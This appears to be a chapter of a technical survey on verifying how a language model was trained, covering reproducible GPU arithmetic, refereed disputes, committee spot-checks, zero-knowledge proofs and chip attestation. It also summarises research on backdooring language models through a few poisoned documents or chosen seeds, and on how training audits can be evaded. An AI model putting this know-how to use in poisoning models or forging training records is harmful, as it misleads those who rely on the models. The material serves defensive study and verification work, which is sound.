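Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in which a GPU multiplies four pairs of 16-bit numbers and adds the products:

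65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The answer should be about 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0.

Verde avoids such differences with a library called RepOps, which performs floating-point operations in the same order on every GPU. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU compute different sums in parallel, since they don't affect one another, but adds the terms within each sum one after another in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer training took than with PyTorch, a standard framework that uses NVIDIA's optimised routines:

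| Model and task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Larger models generally slow down less because they keep the GPU busy even with the restriction. At the best of these rates, two trainers together use about 3.3 times the GPU time of one ordinary run. All these tests used a single GPU and 32-bit arithmetic, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs, usually at lower precision.

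Donaghy and colleagues removed both limits for Open-1B, which they trained on 48 GPUs, but with a larger slowdown. On one machine with eight GPUs, reproducible 16-bit training was 12.2 times slower than optimised PyTorch. Switching much of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers reduced the slowdown to 6.8 times on one machine and 5.2 times on six. The model's final training loss was somewhat worse than that of a 16-bit comparison run. The 5.2 figure excludes hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing included, their figures imply a slowdown of about 6.7 times on six machines. They expect to eliminate most of the hashing time by doing it on the GPUs.

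Srivastava and colleagues tried to avoid fixing the order of operations. In their scheme, an auditor retrains the model and a binary search finds the disputed step. The trainer computes at higher precision, rounds the results, and logs the close rounding decisions so that the auditor can copy them. According to Arun and colleagues, this makes training only 1.2 to 1.4 times slower, but the log takes 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights, or 18 terabytes for a million steps. They also object that the extra precision may not always be enough to offset hardware differences.

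Badash and colleagues reproduce the GPU's behaviour on an ordinary processor, without changing the trainer's software. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs add and round, and matched the results of large matrix multiplications bit for bit. The referee would only need to know which GPU B used. This could settle a dispute over one multiplication, but an ordinary processor is far too slow for E to repeat the whole stage that way.

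*TAO* (2025) drops the requirement for identical bits. A challenger recomputes parts of the model, compares the differences with limits measured beforehand for each operation, and continues the search within the part whose differences exceed those limits. Two complete training runs would still diverge too much for this method, so the challenger would have to start from one of B's own checkpoints.

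### One trainer and a committee

*OVIG* also accepts small differences, and it needs only one full training run. Every committee member replays the same randomly drawn intervals, the committee compares gradients at their endpoints, and the majority decides whether the trainer passes.

The members examine the whole distribution of gradient differences, because an average could obscure a few large ones. Before training, someone replays a short honest run on several kinds of GPU to learn how large the differences normally are. The limit is three times that size.

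The researchers calibrated the method on ten GPU models from NVIDIA and AMD, using the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Even without the safety factor of three, they rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. When they applied a limit calibrated on one dataset to another, they rejected up to 1.1 per cent of honest intervals.

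To test detection, they falsified 200 of 1,000 intervals by dropping part of each batch, reusing old gradients, lowering the precision or altering the inputs. They caught every false interval and rejected no honest ones. They also tested an attacker who knows the gradient limit and manipulates the gradients as far as it allows. With no check, this attacker changed 86 per cent of the targeted predictions in Qwen3-4B and all of them in BERT-large and ResNet-152. With the gradient limit, the attacker changed none. A check on the distance between weights, as in *Proof-of-Learning*, let the attacker change every targeted prediction in Qwen3-4B over intervals of 2,000 steps.

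These detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee replays, so a trainer who falsified just one would usually escape, as with any spot-check. The researchers estimated the costs for a million-step run with a committee of five, in which the trainer adjusts only about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights:

| Intervals replayed | Extra computation | Deposit required |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $2,436 |
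| 5% | 14.3% | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $181 |

A hospital should plan for more than this, because five members who each replay 5 per cent of a run together repeat a quarter of its steps. The run also used a simple optimizer that keeps no state between steps. The method can replay AdamW, which does keep state, but the researchers exclude attacks on that state.

The committee must have an honest majority, which is a stronger assumption than Verde's. If 30 per cent of the available members are corrupt and collude, a random committee of five has a corrupt majority about 16 per cent of the time. If five trainers were drawn from the same pool for refereed delegation, all five would be corrupt only about 0.2 per cent of the time, but the hospital would have to pay for five full runs.

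### What deposits and penalties add

A trainer who faces only a small chance of exposure may decide to cheat. *OVIG* therefore requires the trainer to put down a deposit and lose some or all of it if an interval fails. Let R be the trainer's fee, L the penalty, p the chance of catching the fraud, and η the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest trainer. Let S be what the trainer saves by cheating and V any private gain if the false result passes. Honest training pays better when

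(p − η)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V

Suppose B's fee is $1 million, η is 0.5 per cent and the committee replays 25 of 500 intervals. If B skips half the intervals to save $500,000, the committee is almost certain to catch it, and losing the fee outweighs the saving even without a penalty. If a competitor instead offers B $1 million to poison a single interval, p is 5 per cent, and the penalty has to exceed about $20 million to deter B.

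The deposits in the table are much smaller because the run they protect is cheap. Each is about $24 divided by the share of intervals replayed, plus the committee's fee. By the same formula, a $1,000 bribe would outweigh the $493 deposit unless the trainer's fee was above roughly $20,000.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also aims to make cheating unprofitable instead of impossible, because nobody knows how to check training efficiently with a guarantee against every attack. This approach assumes that trainers want money and can estimate their odds of being caught, so it offers little protection against an employee with a grudge or a government that wants a backdoor in the hospital's model.

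Verifiers also need an incentive to check the work. If penalties deter almost all cheating, a verifier who approves everything without looking will almost always be right. This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues propose a "capture-the-flag" protocol that rewards verifiers for real checking even when no trainer cheats.

### Finding a second run for A, B and C

A, B and C cannot check one another's results, because each trained a different stage. If B reports W_B, neither A nor C has a result for that stage to compare with it. To use refereed delegation on the whole history, the hospital would need a second trainer for each of the three stages, and duplicating A's pretraining would cost the most. If both pretraining runs were also 6.7 times slower than normal, together they would cost about 13 times as much as one ordinary run.

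The hospital should choose the duplicate trainers itself, because B could pick a friend. Arun and colleagues add that trainers who use the same outside data centre may suffer related faults.

A challenger needs less computation if the stage is reproducible to the last bit, because it can replay one segment between two of B's committed checkpoints and object if the final hash differs. B and the challenger then agree on the start of the segment and disagree on its end, so the referee can run Verde's search within it. Donaghy and colleagues set up checks of Open-1B similarly. They published a checkpoint every 100 steps, and their audit software repeats the work of all 48 GPUs one after another on a single device. They want many auditors to certify different steps and together cover the whole run. The original training took about 1,300 GPU-days, so full coverage would take at least that much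 work. A false step stays hidden until an honest auditor checks it.

C has some reason to challenge B, since customers may blame C for B's backdoor, but B and C might also collude. An independent challenger would need A's weights and B's medical texts. B may have promised to keep those texts private, whereas Donaghy and colleagues could publish everything. Neither Verde nor *OVIG* hides the training data from the people who do the checking. The contract would also have to set a deadline for challenges, require B to keep its checkpoints until then, and specify that anyone who stops answering the referee loses the dispute.

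### Use in decentralised training networks

Refereed delegation already settles disputes over blockchain transactions. Gensyn, the company behind Verde and Open-1B, cites the services Arbitrum and Optimism as examples, where the blockchain's validators act as referee. *Refereed Learning* reports that one of the 2013 protocols is also in commercial use among competing parties, which appears to refer to Verde.

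That use does not seem to include live training. In November 2026 Gensyn listed RL Swarm, its framework for training across the internet, among its archived products and wrote in its documentation that "no official swarms are running at this time." The company's current tool for reproducible execution runs finished models. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn Judge* (2026) describes a Gensyn product that uses Verde when several computers evaluate the same model and disagree. Delphi, which Gensyn launched in April (Gensyn, 2026), is a market where people bet on outcomes and AI models decide who won.

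Other networks use different methods. *MAGNET* sends disputes to a panel of notaries who must each post a deposit, but its developers had not yet validated part of its protection against tampering on the live network. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a decentralised network for reinforcement learning with its own verification pipeline. Open-1B is the largest of these examples to use Verde's reproducible operations for training, but a single company trained it on rented machines, with no rival trainer to dispute the result.

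## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Every check so far requires someone other than B to repeat part of B's work using B's medical texts. A proof of training avoids this by having B run the stage and then compute a short file showing that its stated steps lead from the committed inputs to the committed output. In the best systems, the hospital can check this file in a fraction of a second without seeing the texts or the weights. The obstacle is that making the file still takes many times as much computation as the training.

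Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the idea a formal definition. "Zero-knowledge" means that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. For B's stage, the claim is that B knows two sets of weights, x_A and x_B, such that

x_A opens W_A, x_B opens W_B, and x_B = T_B(x_A)

where T_B uses the texts and settings that open data_B and settings_B. The hash chain could not test the last equation, which is why B could file random bytes.

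### Writing a training step as equations

Proof systems work on equations between whole numbers, so the trainer first has to write the training step in that form. Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts w · x for an input x whose correct answer is y. With an error of ½(wx − y)² and a learning rate of ¼, one step of plain gradient descent becomes:

a = w · x

b = a − y

g = b · x

4(w − w′) = g

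If w = 3, x = 2 and y = 4, then a = 6, b = 2, g = 4 and w′ = 2. If a trainer claims that w′ = 1 instead, the last equation becomes 8 = 4, which is false. Cryptographers call these equations constraints, and one training step of a language model has trillions of them. The numbers are remainders after division by a large prime p, so they always stay below p.

Some functions in a language model, such as exponentials, are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the system publishes a table of inputs and outputs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used appears in the table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables with 2¹⁶ entries.

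The hospital cannot read trillions of equations, so proof systems use random checks that a false claim almost never passes. Suppose B claims that K is the product of two n × n matrices, M and N. Computing the product directly takes about n³ multiplications of individual numbers. The hospital can instead pick a random vector r and compare M(Nr) with Kr, which takes about 3n². If K is wrong, the two results match with probability at most 1/p. For n = 16,384, the check needs about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than the original calculation.

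The hospital would still need to hold the matrices. To avoid that, B encodes each matrix as a polynomial and commits to it. A protocol called sumcheck then uses a series of random questions to reduce the whole claim to the value of each polynomial at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at a random point with probability at most d/p, and Liao and colleagues use a p of about 2²⁵⁴. B can derive the questions by hashing everything it has committed to so far. B and the verifier then don't need to exchange messages to produce the proof, and anyone can check it years later.

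B also has to prove that its weights match W_A, so the proof must include a hash calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that SHA-256 needs about 7,500 constraints for each 64-byte block, while Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, needs about 75 per call. The hospital's 140-gigabyte model has about 2.2 billion such blocks. The paper assumes that 1,024 GPUs can process a billion constraints a second. At that speed, proving the SHA-256 hash of one checkpoint would take about four and a half hours. Trainers who may want proofs later should therefore include a second, proof-friendly commitment in each stage record from the start.

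### A chain whose links carry proofs

Xu and colleagues' training ledger is a plain hash chain, so the trainer can write whatever it likes in an entry. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, published a scheme in October 2025 that keeps the chain but attaches a proof to every link:

hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ), with a proof πₜ

Here Δₜ is the change to the weights, ηₜ is the learning rate, and metaₜ includes the step number and a commitment to the batch. The proof πₜ shows that:

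- the examples in the batch belong to the committed data, and the declared sampling rule selected them
- the change Δₜ follows from those examples under the declared loss and the AdamW rule
- the optimizer's two averages went from their old committed values to the correct new ones
- constants such as the learning rate match a manifest that the trainer hashed before it began

In the plain chain, B can enter a random Δₜ and compute a valid hash hₜ₊₁. When each step also requires a proof, B would have to break the proof system to produce a πₜ for that Δₜ. When Akgül and colleagues changed the learning rate or one of AdamW's constants during a run, the proofs failed immediately.

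The trainer can also prove facts about the data without showing it. In one test, the manifest allowed at most 5 per cent medical examples, and an auditor confirmed, without reading any of the examples, that the run had stayed within this limit. Hiding which examples went into each batch added 6.4 per cent to the proving time.

The scheme covers LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation. The trainer freezes each large matrix W and learns a small correction PQ, so the model uses W + PQ. P has only a few columns and Q only a few rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with 8 columns in P and 8 rows in Q, the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The proof has to cover updates to far fewer weights, but it must still cover the calculation through the whole model.

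Akgül and colleagues report that proving each step takes 16.8 seconds at this size. Proving 10,000 steps one at a time would take about 47 hours, though a trainer can prove several at once. The final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checks it in 181 milliseconds.

The scheme is a clear design for a proved chain, but these figures are weak evidence of the resources one would need. Akgül and colleagues do not name the model they fine-tuned or give its size. Their largest data set, 200,000 examples in batches of 64, gives 3,125 steps per pass, but their figures for combining proofs assume 10,000. They also define hₜ both as a hash of the weights and as the chained value above. A working version would need to record both, because C can check the file it receives only against a hash of the weights.

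### One proof that covers A, B and C

A run of 10,000 steps would leave the hospital with 10,000 proofs. Recursive proofs can replace these with a single proof. Checking a proof is a short computation, so a trainer can write the check as constraints and include it in the next proof. *VeriSBOM* (2026), a paper on proofs for software inventories, describes the result for a function applied repeatedly, zᵢ = f(zᵢ₋₁). Given a proof for zᵢ₋₁, the prover adds one application of f, which in training is one step, and gets a proof for zᵢ that covers everything back to z₀.

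In 2010 Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer applied the idea to groups of parties who do not trust one another. In their method, proof-carrying data, each message travels with a proof that the message and its whole history follow an agreed rule. Their first construction gave every party a small trusted signing card, which later systems no longer need. For the hospital's model, the trainers would pass on three proofs:

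- π_A: W_A is the result of A's declared stage, starting from W₀.
- π_B: there is a valid π_A for W_A, and W_B is the result of B's declared stage, starting from W_A.
- π_C: there is a valid π_B for W_B, and W_C is the result of C's declared stage, starting from W_B.

The hospital checks π_C and hashes the released files to see that they match W_C. It does not have to contact A or B, and it can still verify the proof if they have deleted their checkpoints or gone out of business. The three trainers must agree beforehand on what counts as a permitted stage, including format conversions and optimizer resets.

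This also defeats the collusion in which A records a clean model but secretly gives B a backdoored one. B would have to prove that its stage started from weights that open W_A, and the backdoored weights do not. If A refuses to supply a proof, B can begin the series at W_A. The hospital then has proof of everything that happened to the model after A's stage, but must trust A's account of the pretraining.

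In federated learning, several trainers work on one model at the same time instead of in turn. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma et al., 2026) presents modular proofs of training for this setting.

### What proofs have cost so far

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says training is much harder to prove than running a finished model because it takes a long time, keeps state from step to step, and often uses randomness. The first practical systems for proving training handled only very simple models, such as logistic regression, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

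Haochen Sun and Hongyang Zhang then addressed deep networks in zkDL (2023). They designed a proof for ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and arranged the calculations so that a GPU could prove many of them in parallel. Liao and colleagues report that zkDL produces proofs in under a minute for image classifiers with tens of millions of weights.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that adds recursion. It was tested on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 images per step. Proving a step took 22 minutes, 43 times faster than with a general-purpose recursive system. (Liang and colleagues report about 15 minutes.) The proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however many steps it covers. At 22 minutes a step, proving a training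 run of this classifier with as many steps as Open-1B's would take about 3.4 years, and Open-1B has 160 times as many weights.

The systems for language models get their speed by proving less:

| System | What the trainer proves | Model | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A full training step on 16 images | 10 million weights | 22 minutes | 0.1 s for the whole run |
| Liao and colleagues | A LoRA step on one example | 3 billion weights | 122 s, plus 156 s for commitments | 1.9 s per step |
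| Liao and colleagues | A LoRA step on one example | 13 billion weights (OPT) | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 3.7 s per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | A LoRA step | Not stated | 16.8 s | 0.2 s for the whole run |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on a test text | 13 billion weights | 131 s for the main operations | Under 0.5 s |

The work by Liao and colleagues is the best guide to how much computation C's proofs would need. Suppose C fine-tunes a 13-billion-weight model with LoRA on 10,000 conversations, one per step. At 803 seconds per step, the proofs would take 93 days on one A100 GPU. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the hospital's 70-billion-weight model would need about 500 days, or five days on a hundred GPUs. That is expensive, but a company selling to hospitals could afford it.

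C would run into two limits, because Liao and colleagues adapt only one of the matrices in each layer and do not combine the proofs for different steps. For the 13-billion-weight model, 10,000 steps would produce 2.3 terabytes of commitments and take more than ten hours to check. C would need to add recursion, and nobody has measured its overhead for a model this large.

In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. The hospital could use this to test a model whose weights C wants to keep secret, and C could not tune the model to the test texts because it committed to the weights before seeing them. But the proof does not cover how the model was trained, so C could pass with weights it bought from a competitor.

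### Proofs and rounding

All the systems in the table replace the GPU's floating-point numbers with scaled whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one GPUs normally run. Over a long run, their results would diverge. B would therefore have to release the weights from the whole-number computation, because the proof covers only those. Akgül and colleagues found that this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent.

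Approximations also bring back the problem of tolerances. Akgül and colleagues accept each updated number if it falls within a small interval, which gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom at every step. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that a cheat could exploit such a tolerance repeatedly. They want a guarantee about the exact answer that the rounded arithmetic is meant to approximate.

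In their protocol, the verifier always accepts an honest result within a distance Δ₀ of the exact answer, and almost always rejects any result more than a larger distance Δ away. To maintain the gap between these limits, the verifier works backward from the inputs when it sets the allowed error for each layer of the computation, so that a large error in the output remains detectable at every layer. The protocol also uses only complex numbers of absolute value 1 for its random questions, which keeps errors from growing uncontrollably.

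Das and colleagues proved this for computations made up of additions and multiplications. They have not built a system for training. The number of digits required also grows with the depth of the computation, which is a drawback for a run of a million consecutive steps.

### A design for frontier pretraining

None of this comes close to A's stage. Mauricio Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs would make large-scale training about 500,000 times more expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this describes existing systems and not a basic limit. They designed a scheme for pretraining a model of 405 billion weights, in which the trainer proves only a random sample of the work:

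1. Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the initial weights and an exact description of one step. It then proves one step on examples that the auditor picks.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Separate devices on the cables between machines hash the traffic, so that the trainer cannot invent a run that never took place.
3. Once the log is frozen, the auditor reveals a secret seed to which it committed before the run. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the trainer must prove.
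4. The trainer reruns those steps on its GPUs and proves that each chosen number follows from the committed inputs.

The proof reproduces the GPU's own rounding, at about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. This rules out the shortcut of comparing M(Nr) with Kr, because the two sides round differently even when the trainer is honest. The auditor instead picks 4,605 entries from each matrix product. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, all the picks miss them with a probability of

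0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Proving every entry of one training step would require an estimated 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, which would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about 174 years. Sampling reduces this to 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, or about seven hours on the same GPUs.

They have tested only part of this:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable slows it by 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
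| Hashing during training adds 0.5 to 1.5% | Estimate for an improved version of code that added 1.6 to 3.3% |
| Proving a full step takes seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs about $14,000 | Estimate for 405 billion weights, at a proving speed that they say may be optimistic |
| The trainer's total extra cost is 2 to 10% of a $100 million run | Estimate |
| A deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away | Forecast |

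The measured part is useful on its own because its overhead is only a few per cent, far below Open-1B's fivefold slowdown. But the tests covered only repeated runs on one kind of processor, whereas Open-1B's steps give the same bits on different kinds. The tests also covered only one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Another common method splits each matrix across the GPUs in one machine, and the repeatable settings available for it cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to fix this.

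Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of a training step in the GPU's own arithmetic, even for a language model with a million weights. Kaizen covered ten million weights, but in whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the missing proof the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. The title of their paper is therefore stronger than its evidence. They give good reasons to think that frontier-scale proofs are possible, and they show that one necessary ingredient is practical.

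A finished version would still share the weakness of other spot-checks. If it sampled 1,000 steps in a run of 100,000, a trainer who falsified a single step would escape detection 99 per cent of the time. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million. The low headline cost assumes only ten full-step proofs, along with thousands of cheaper proofs that mostly check one operation each.

The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word. Many leading models depend on at least one of these. The scheme needs far fewer proofs to check only whether a trainer used more computing power than it declared. A larger model would not match the committed description, and extra steps would show up in the traffic between machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that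 this check would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

### How a chip attests to a training run

Attestation replaces the proof with a signed statement from the hardware about which software ran on which inputs. The computer does the training once, in its normal arithmetic, and the verifier needs no tolerance. It works like this for B's stage:

1. The manufacturer puts a private signing key inside the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The machine's owner cannot read the private key.
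2. As the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it and adds the result to a protected register: new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the program). This is a small hash chain, so B cannot later remove a program from it.
3. The training program hashes the weights, texts and settings it loads, runs the stage, and hashes the weights it produces.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with those hashes and a fresh random number from the verifier.
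5. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the register's value with the one that the published training software should give.

Unlike B, the chip signs only what the measured program outputs, including the hash of the weights that program computed. B could add the signed statement, or a commitment to it, to its stage record before anchoring the record.

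AICert, an open-source tool from Mithril Security, is a small working example. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to measure the machine's firmware, operating system and training software. It then issues a certificate that ties these and the training data to the hash of the finished weights. This adds little overhead to training, because the chip does none of the arithmetic. But a Trusted Platform Module does not shield the machine's memory while the program runs. On a rented machine, the module is often virtual and run by the cloud company, so the hospital would have to trust that company too.

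Confidential GPUs offer more protection by keeping the data in their memory out of reach of the machine's owner, encrypting whatever leaves the chip, and producing their own attestations. The encryption can slow training a lot when several GPUs train one model, because they exchange gradients at every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that confidential mode made training on four GPUs take eight times as long on average, and over 40 times as long in the worst case. NVIDIA says its later Blackwell chips encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware with almost no loss of speed. If that holds for large training runs, attestation would be the least computationally demanding way to cover A's pretraining.

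Akgül and colleagues report a much smaller overhead, 3 to 6 per cent, because only the program that selects the batches and fixes the settings runs in a protected area of the processor. The zero-knowledge proof covers the training arithmetic, which runs outside that area.

### What the hospital has to trust

A hospital that accepts an attestation trusts the manufacturer to have designed the chip properly, kept its certificate keys safe, and issued certificates only for real chips. It also trusts whoever guards the machine and whoever wrote the training software, since an accurate measurement of a faulty program is of little use. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of commercial secure hardware, in some cases obtaining the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign statements about training that never took place, so B could again file random bytes.

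Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a handful of companies make this hardware, which is a problem if the verifier is a government that distrusts the country where those companies are based. They estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. Their own scheme only partly avoids the trust problem, because somebody has to build and guard the devices that monitor the network cables.

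With a proof of training, the hospital has to trust the mathematics and the program that turns a training step into equations, but not B's machines. If the programmer forgets an equation, B may be able to prove a false step. Some compact proof systems also start from secret numbers that their creators must destroy, since anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs.

The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 may matter for both methods. Many chips sign attestations with elliptic-curve keys, which owners cannot easily replace. The commitments that Liao and colleagues use also depend on an elliptic curve, although nobody has said publicly whether the new findings affect that one. Proof systems called STARKs rely on hash functions instead. In Akgül and colleagues' comparison, a STARK proof was larger (5.7 megabytes rather than 4.1) but slightly faster to check, so a trainer choosing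 a system now would lose little by using a STARK. As with signatures, an attestation or proof keeps its value if the trainer anchored it before anyone could forge it.

The hospital can also combine the two methods. A could attest to its pretraining, which is far too large to prove, while C proves a LoRA fine-tuning run. C's proof could check the chip's signature on W_A instead of checking π_A. B's stage would need its own proof or attestation, depending on how many weights it adjusts. The hospital would then have evidence for every stage, but anyone who stole the signing key from A's chip could still replace the pretrained model.

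## What correct computation leaves unproved

Suppose A, B and C give the hospital one recursive proof covering every step from A's random initial weights to the released model. The hospital then knows that the declared code, run on the committed data with the stated settings and seeds, produces exactly this model. It still does not know where the data came from, whether they were fit to train on, why C used those seeds, or how the model will behave with patients.

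### Poisoned data inside a valid commitment

A commitment identifies data but does not show that they are accurate or licensed. B can label its collection "licensed medical journals", commit to pirated copies full of wrong drug doses, and prove every step of training on them. If B opens the commitment, the hospital can read the texts and perhaps spot the errors, but B's right to use the texts depends on contracts outside the files.

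Deliberately harmful texts are harder to find, because an attacker needs so few of them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models difficult to poison.

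C's fine-tuning stage is also vulnerable to poisoning. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

The hospital's model is about five times larger than any that Souly and colleagues pretrained, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so C's stage might weaken a backdoor introduced in B's, but the hospital can't rely on that.

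Reading a random sample of the committed documents would probably not reveal a small number of poisoned ones. In a collection the size of Open-1B's, with 332.2 million documents, a sample of 10,000 would have a less than 1 per cent chance of including any of 250 poisoned documents. For a 95 per cent chance, reviewers would have to read about four million documents, and they would still have to recognise a poisoned one.

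*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called proof-of-training-steps. To check a step, the auditor needs the full preceding checkpoint, the declared batch, the settings and seeds, and the same hardware as the trainer. The auditor freezes the early layers and repeats the step for only the last ones, starting with the layer that produces the next-word predictions. If the resulting weights differ from the trainer's by more than honest repetitions normally do, the auditor rejects the step.

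They tested this by fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. When the trainer declared a batch clean but had poisoned about a tenth of it, checking only the last layer revealed the poisoning in most of the models. In Llama-3.2-1B, that check revealed it only when half the batch was poisoned, though checking a few more layers helped. A check was up to three times faster than the training step. The method is a poor fit for LoRA, which doesn't adjust the last layer.

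PoTS compares the declared batch with the one the trainer used. A proof of training already rules out a mismatch, so the method is useful mainly to a hospital without such a proof. If B honestly declares a poisoned batch, the auditor trains on the same data, gets the same weights and accepts the step. A tenth of a batch is also a much larger share of poisoned data than 250 documents scattered across a pretraining run.

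If somebody later discovers the trigger phrase, the hospital can have the trainers open their data commitments and search for it.

### Choosing the random seed

A trainer can also influence the result without touching the data or the code. A simple way is to train with twenty random seeds and keep the best run. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for two simple kinds of model, a trainer who controls only the random numbers can hide a backdoor while following the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with full access to the weights and data. The paper leaves open whether the same is possible with other popular training methods.

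The order of the data also matters. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which an attacker could stop a model from learning, or teach it behaviour absent from the data, just by reordering the data.

A trainer can still choose its seed even when the seed is derived from the data. In the scheme by Choi and colleagues, the trainer hashes the dataset together with a 32-bit number it chooses, so that it can run several experiments. This gives it about 4.3 billion seeds to pick from.

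Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them honestly, or several servers generate them together. A public randomness beacon is a permanent service of the third kind. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a beacon called drand, whose operators jointly publish a new value every three seconds. Nobody can predict the values unless a threshold number of operators collude. The paper's system uses them to choose which items of a private dataset an auditor will see. A beacon value ρ could also replace the Bitcoin block in the seed rule described earlier, if it is published after C anchors its plan commitment p_C. C would then compute seed = H(ρ ‖ p_C) and derive the batch order from it, and C's proof of training would cover this calculation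 along with the training steps.

The seed depends on p_C, which includes C's public key, so every plan and every trainer gets a different seed. Zhao and colleagues, who take their seeds from the previous block of a blockchain, repeat a warning that someone else could present the finished model as their own work if the seed does not depend on the trainer's identity.

The hospital does not have to rely on a single beacon. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) suggests combining bits from NIST's beacon, which releases 512 bits a minute, with bits from other sources. The result is random as long as at least one source is. This is a sensible precaution now that elliptic-curve signatures, which drand uses to produce its values, are in doubt.

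C could still file several plans and abandon those whose seeds it disliked, much as it could resubmit a run until it passed a spot-check. Karamuk and colleagues suggest agreeing on a name for the commitment in advance and having several independent servers accept only one commitment under that name. The auditor then queries the servers directly, because a data holder who dislikes the draw might claim that the registration failed. If this scheme were applied to training, abandoning a run under the agreed name would count against C. A crash need not, since C can resume from a checkpoint with the same seed.

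Public seeds limit only the random choices. If the hospital also relies on C to design the model and select the data, C can still do harm through those decisions.

### Proving that no other data had an influence

B can prove that it used a certain journal article by proving one step whose batch contains it. But B has to account for every step to prove that the examination questions never influenced the model. A spot-check cannot support this claim, because the questions may have entered training during a segment that nobody replayed.

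The record must also go back to the initial weights. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that a verified record rules out other data only if the initial model was random. If the hospital's proof starts at W_A, A's model may already have learned the questions, and B and C could train honestly without removing what it had learned. The optimizer state can also carry the influence of earlier data. Liu and Sharma's certificate, which can be used to check both inclusion and exclusion, therefore assumes that the verifier has the complete starting state.

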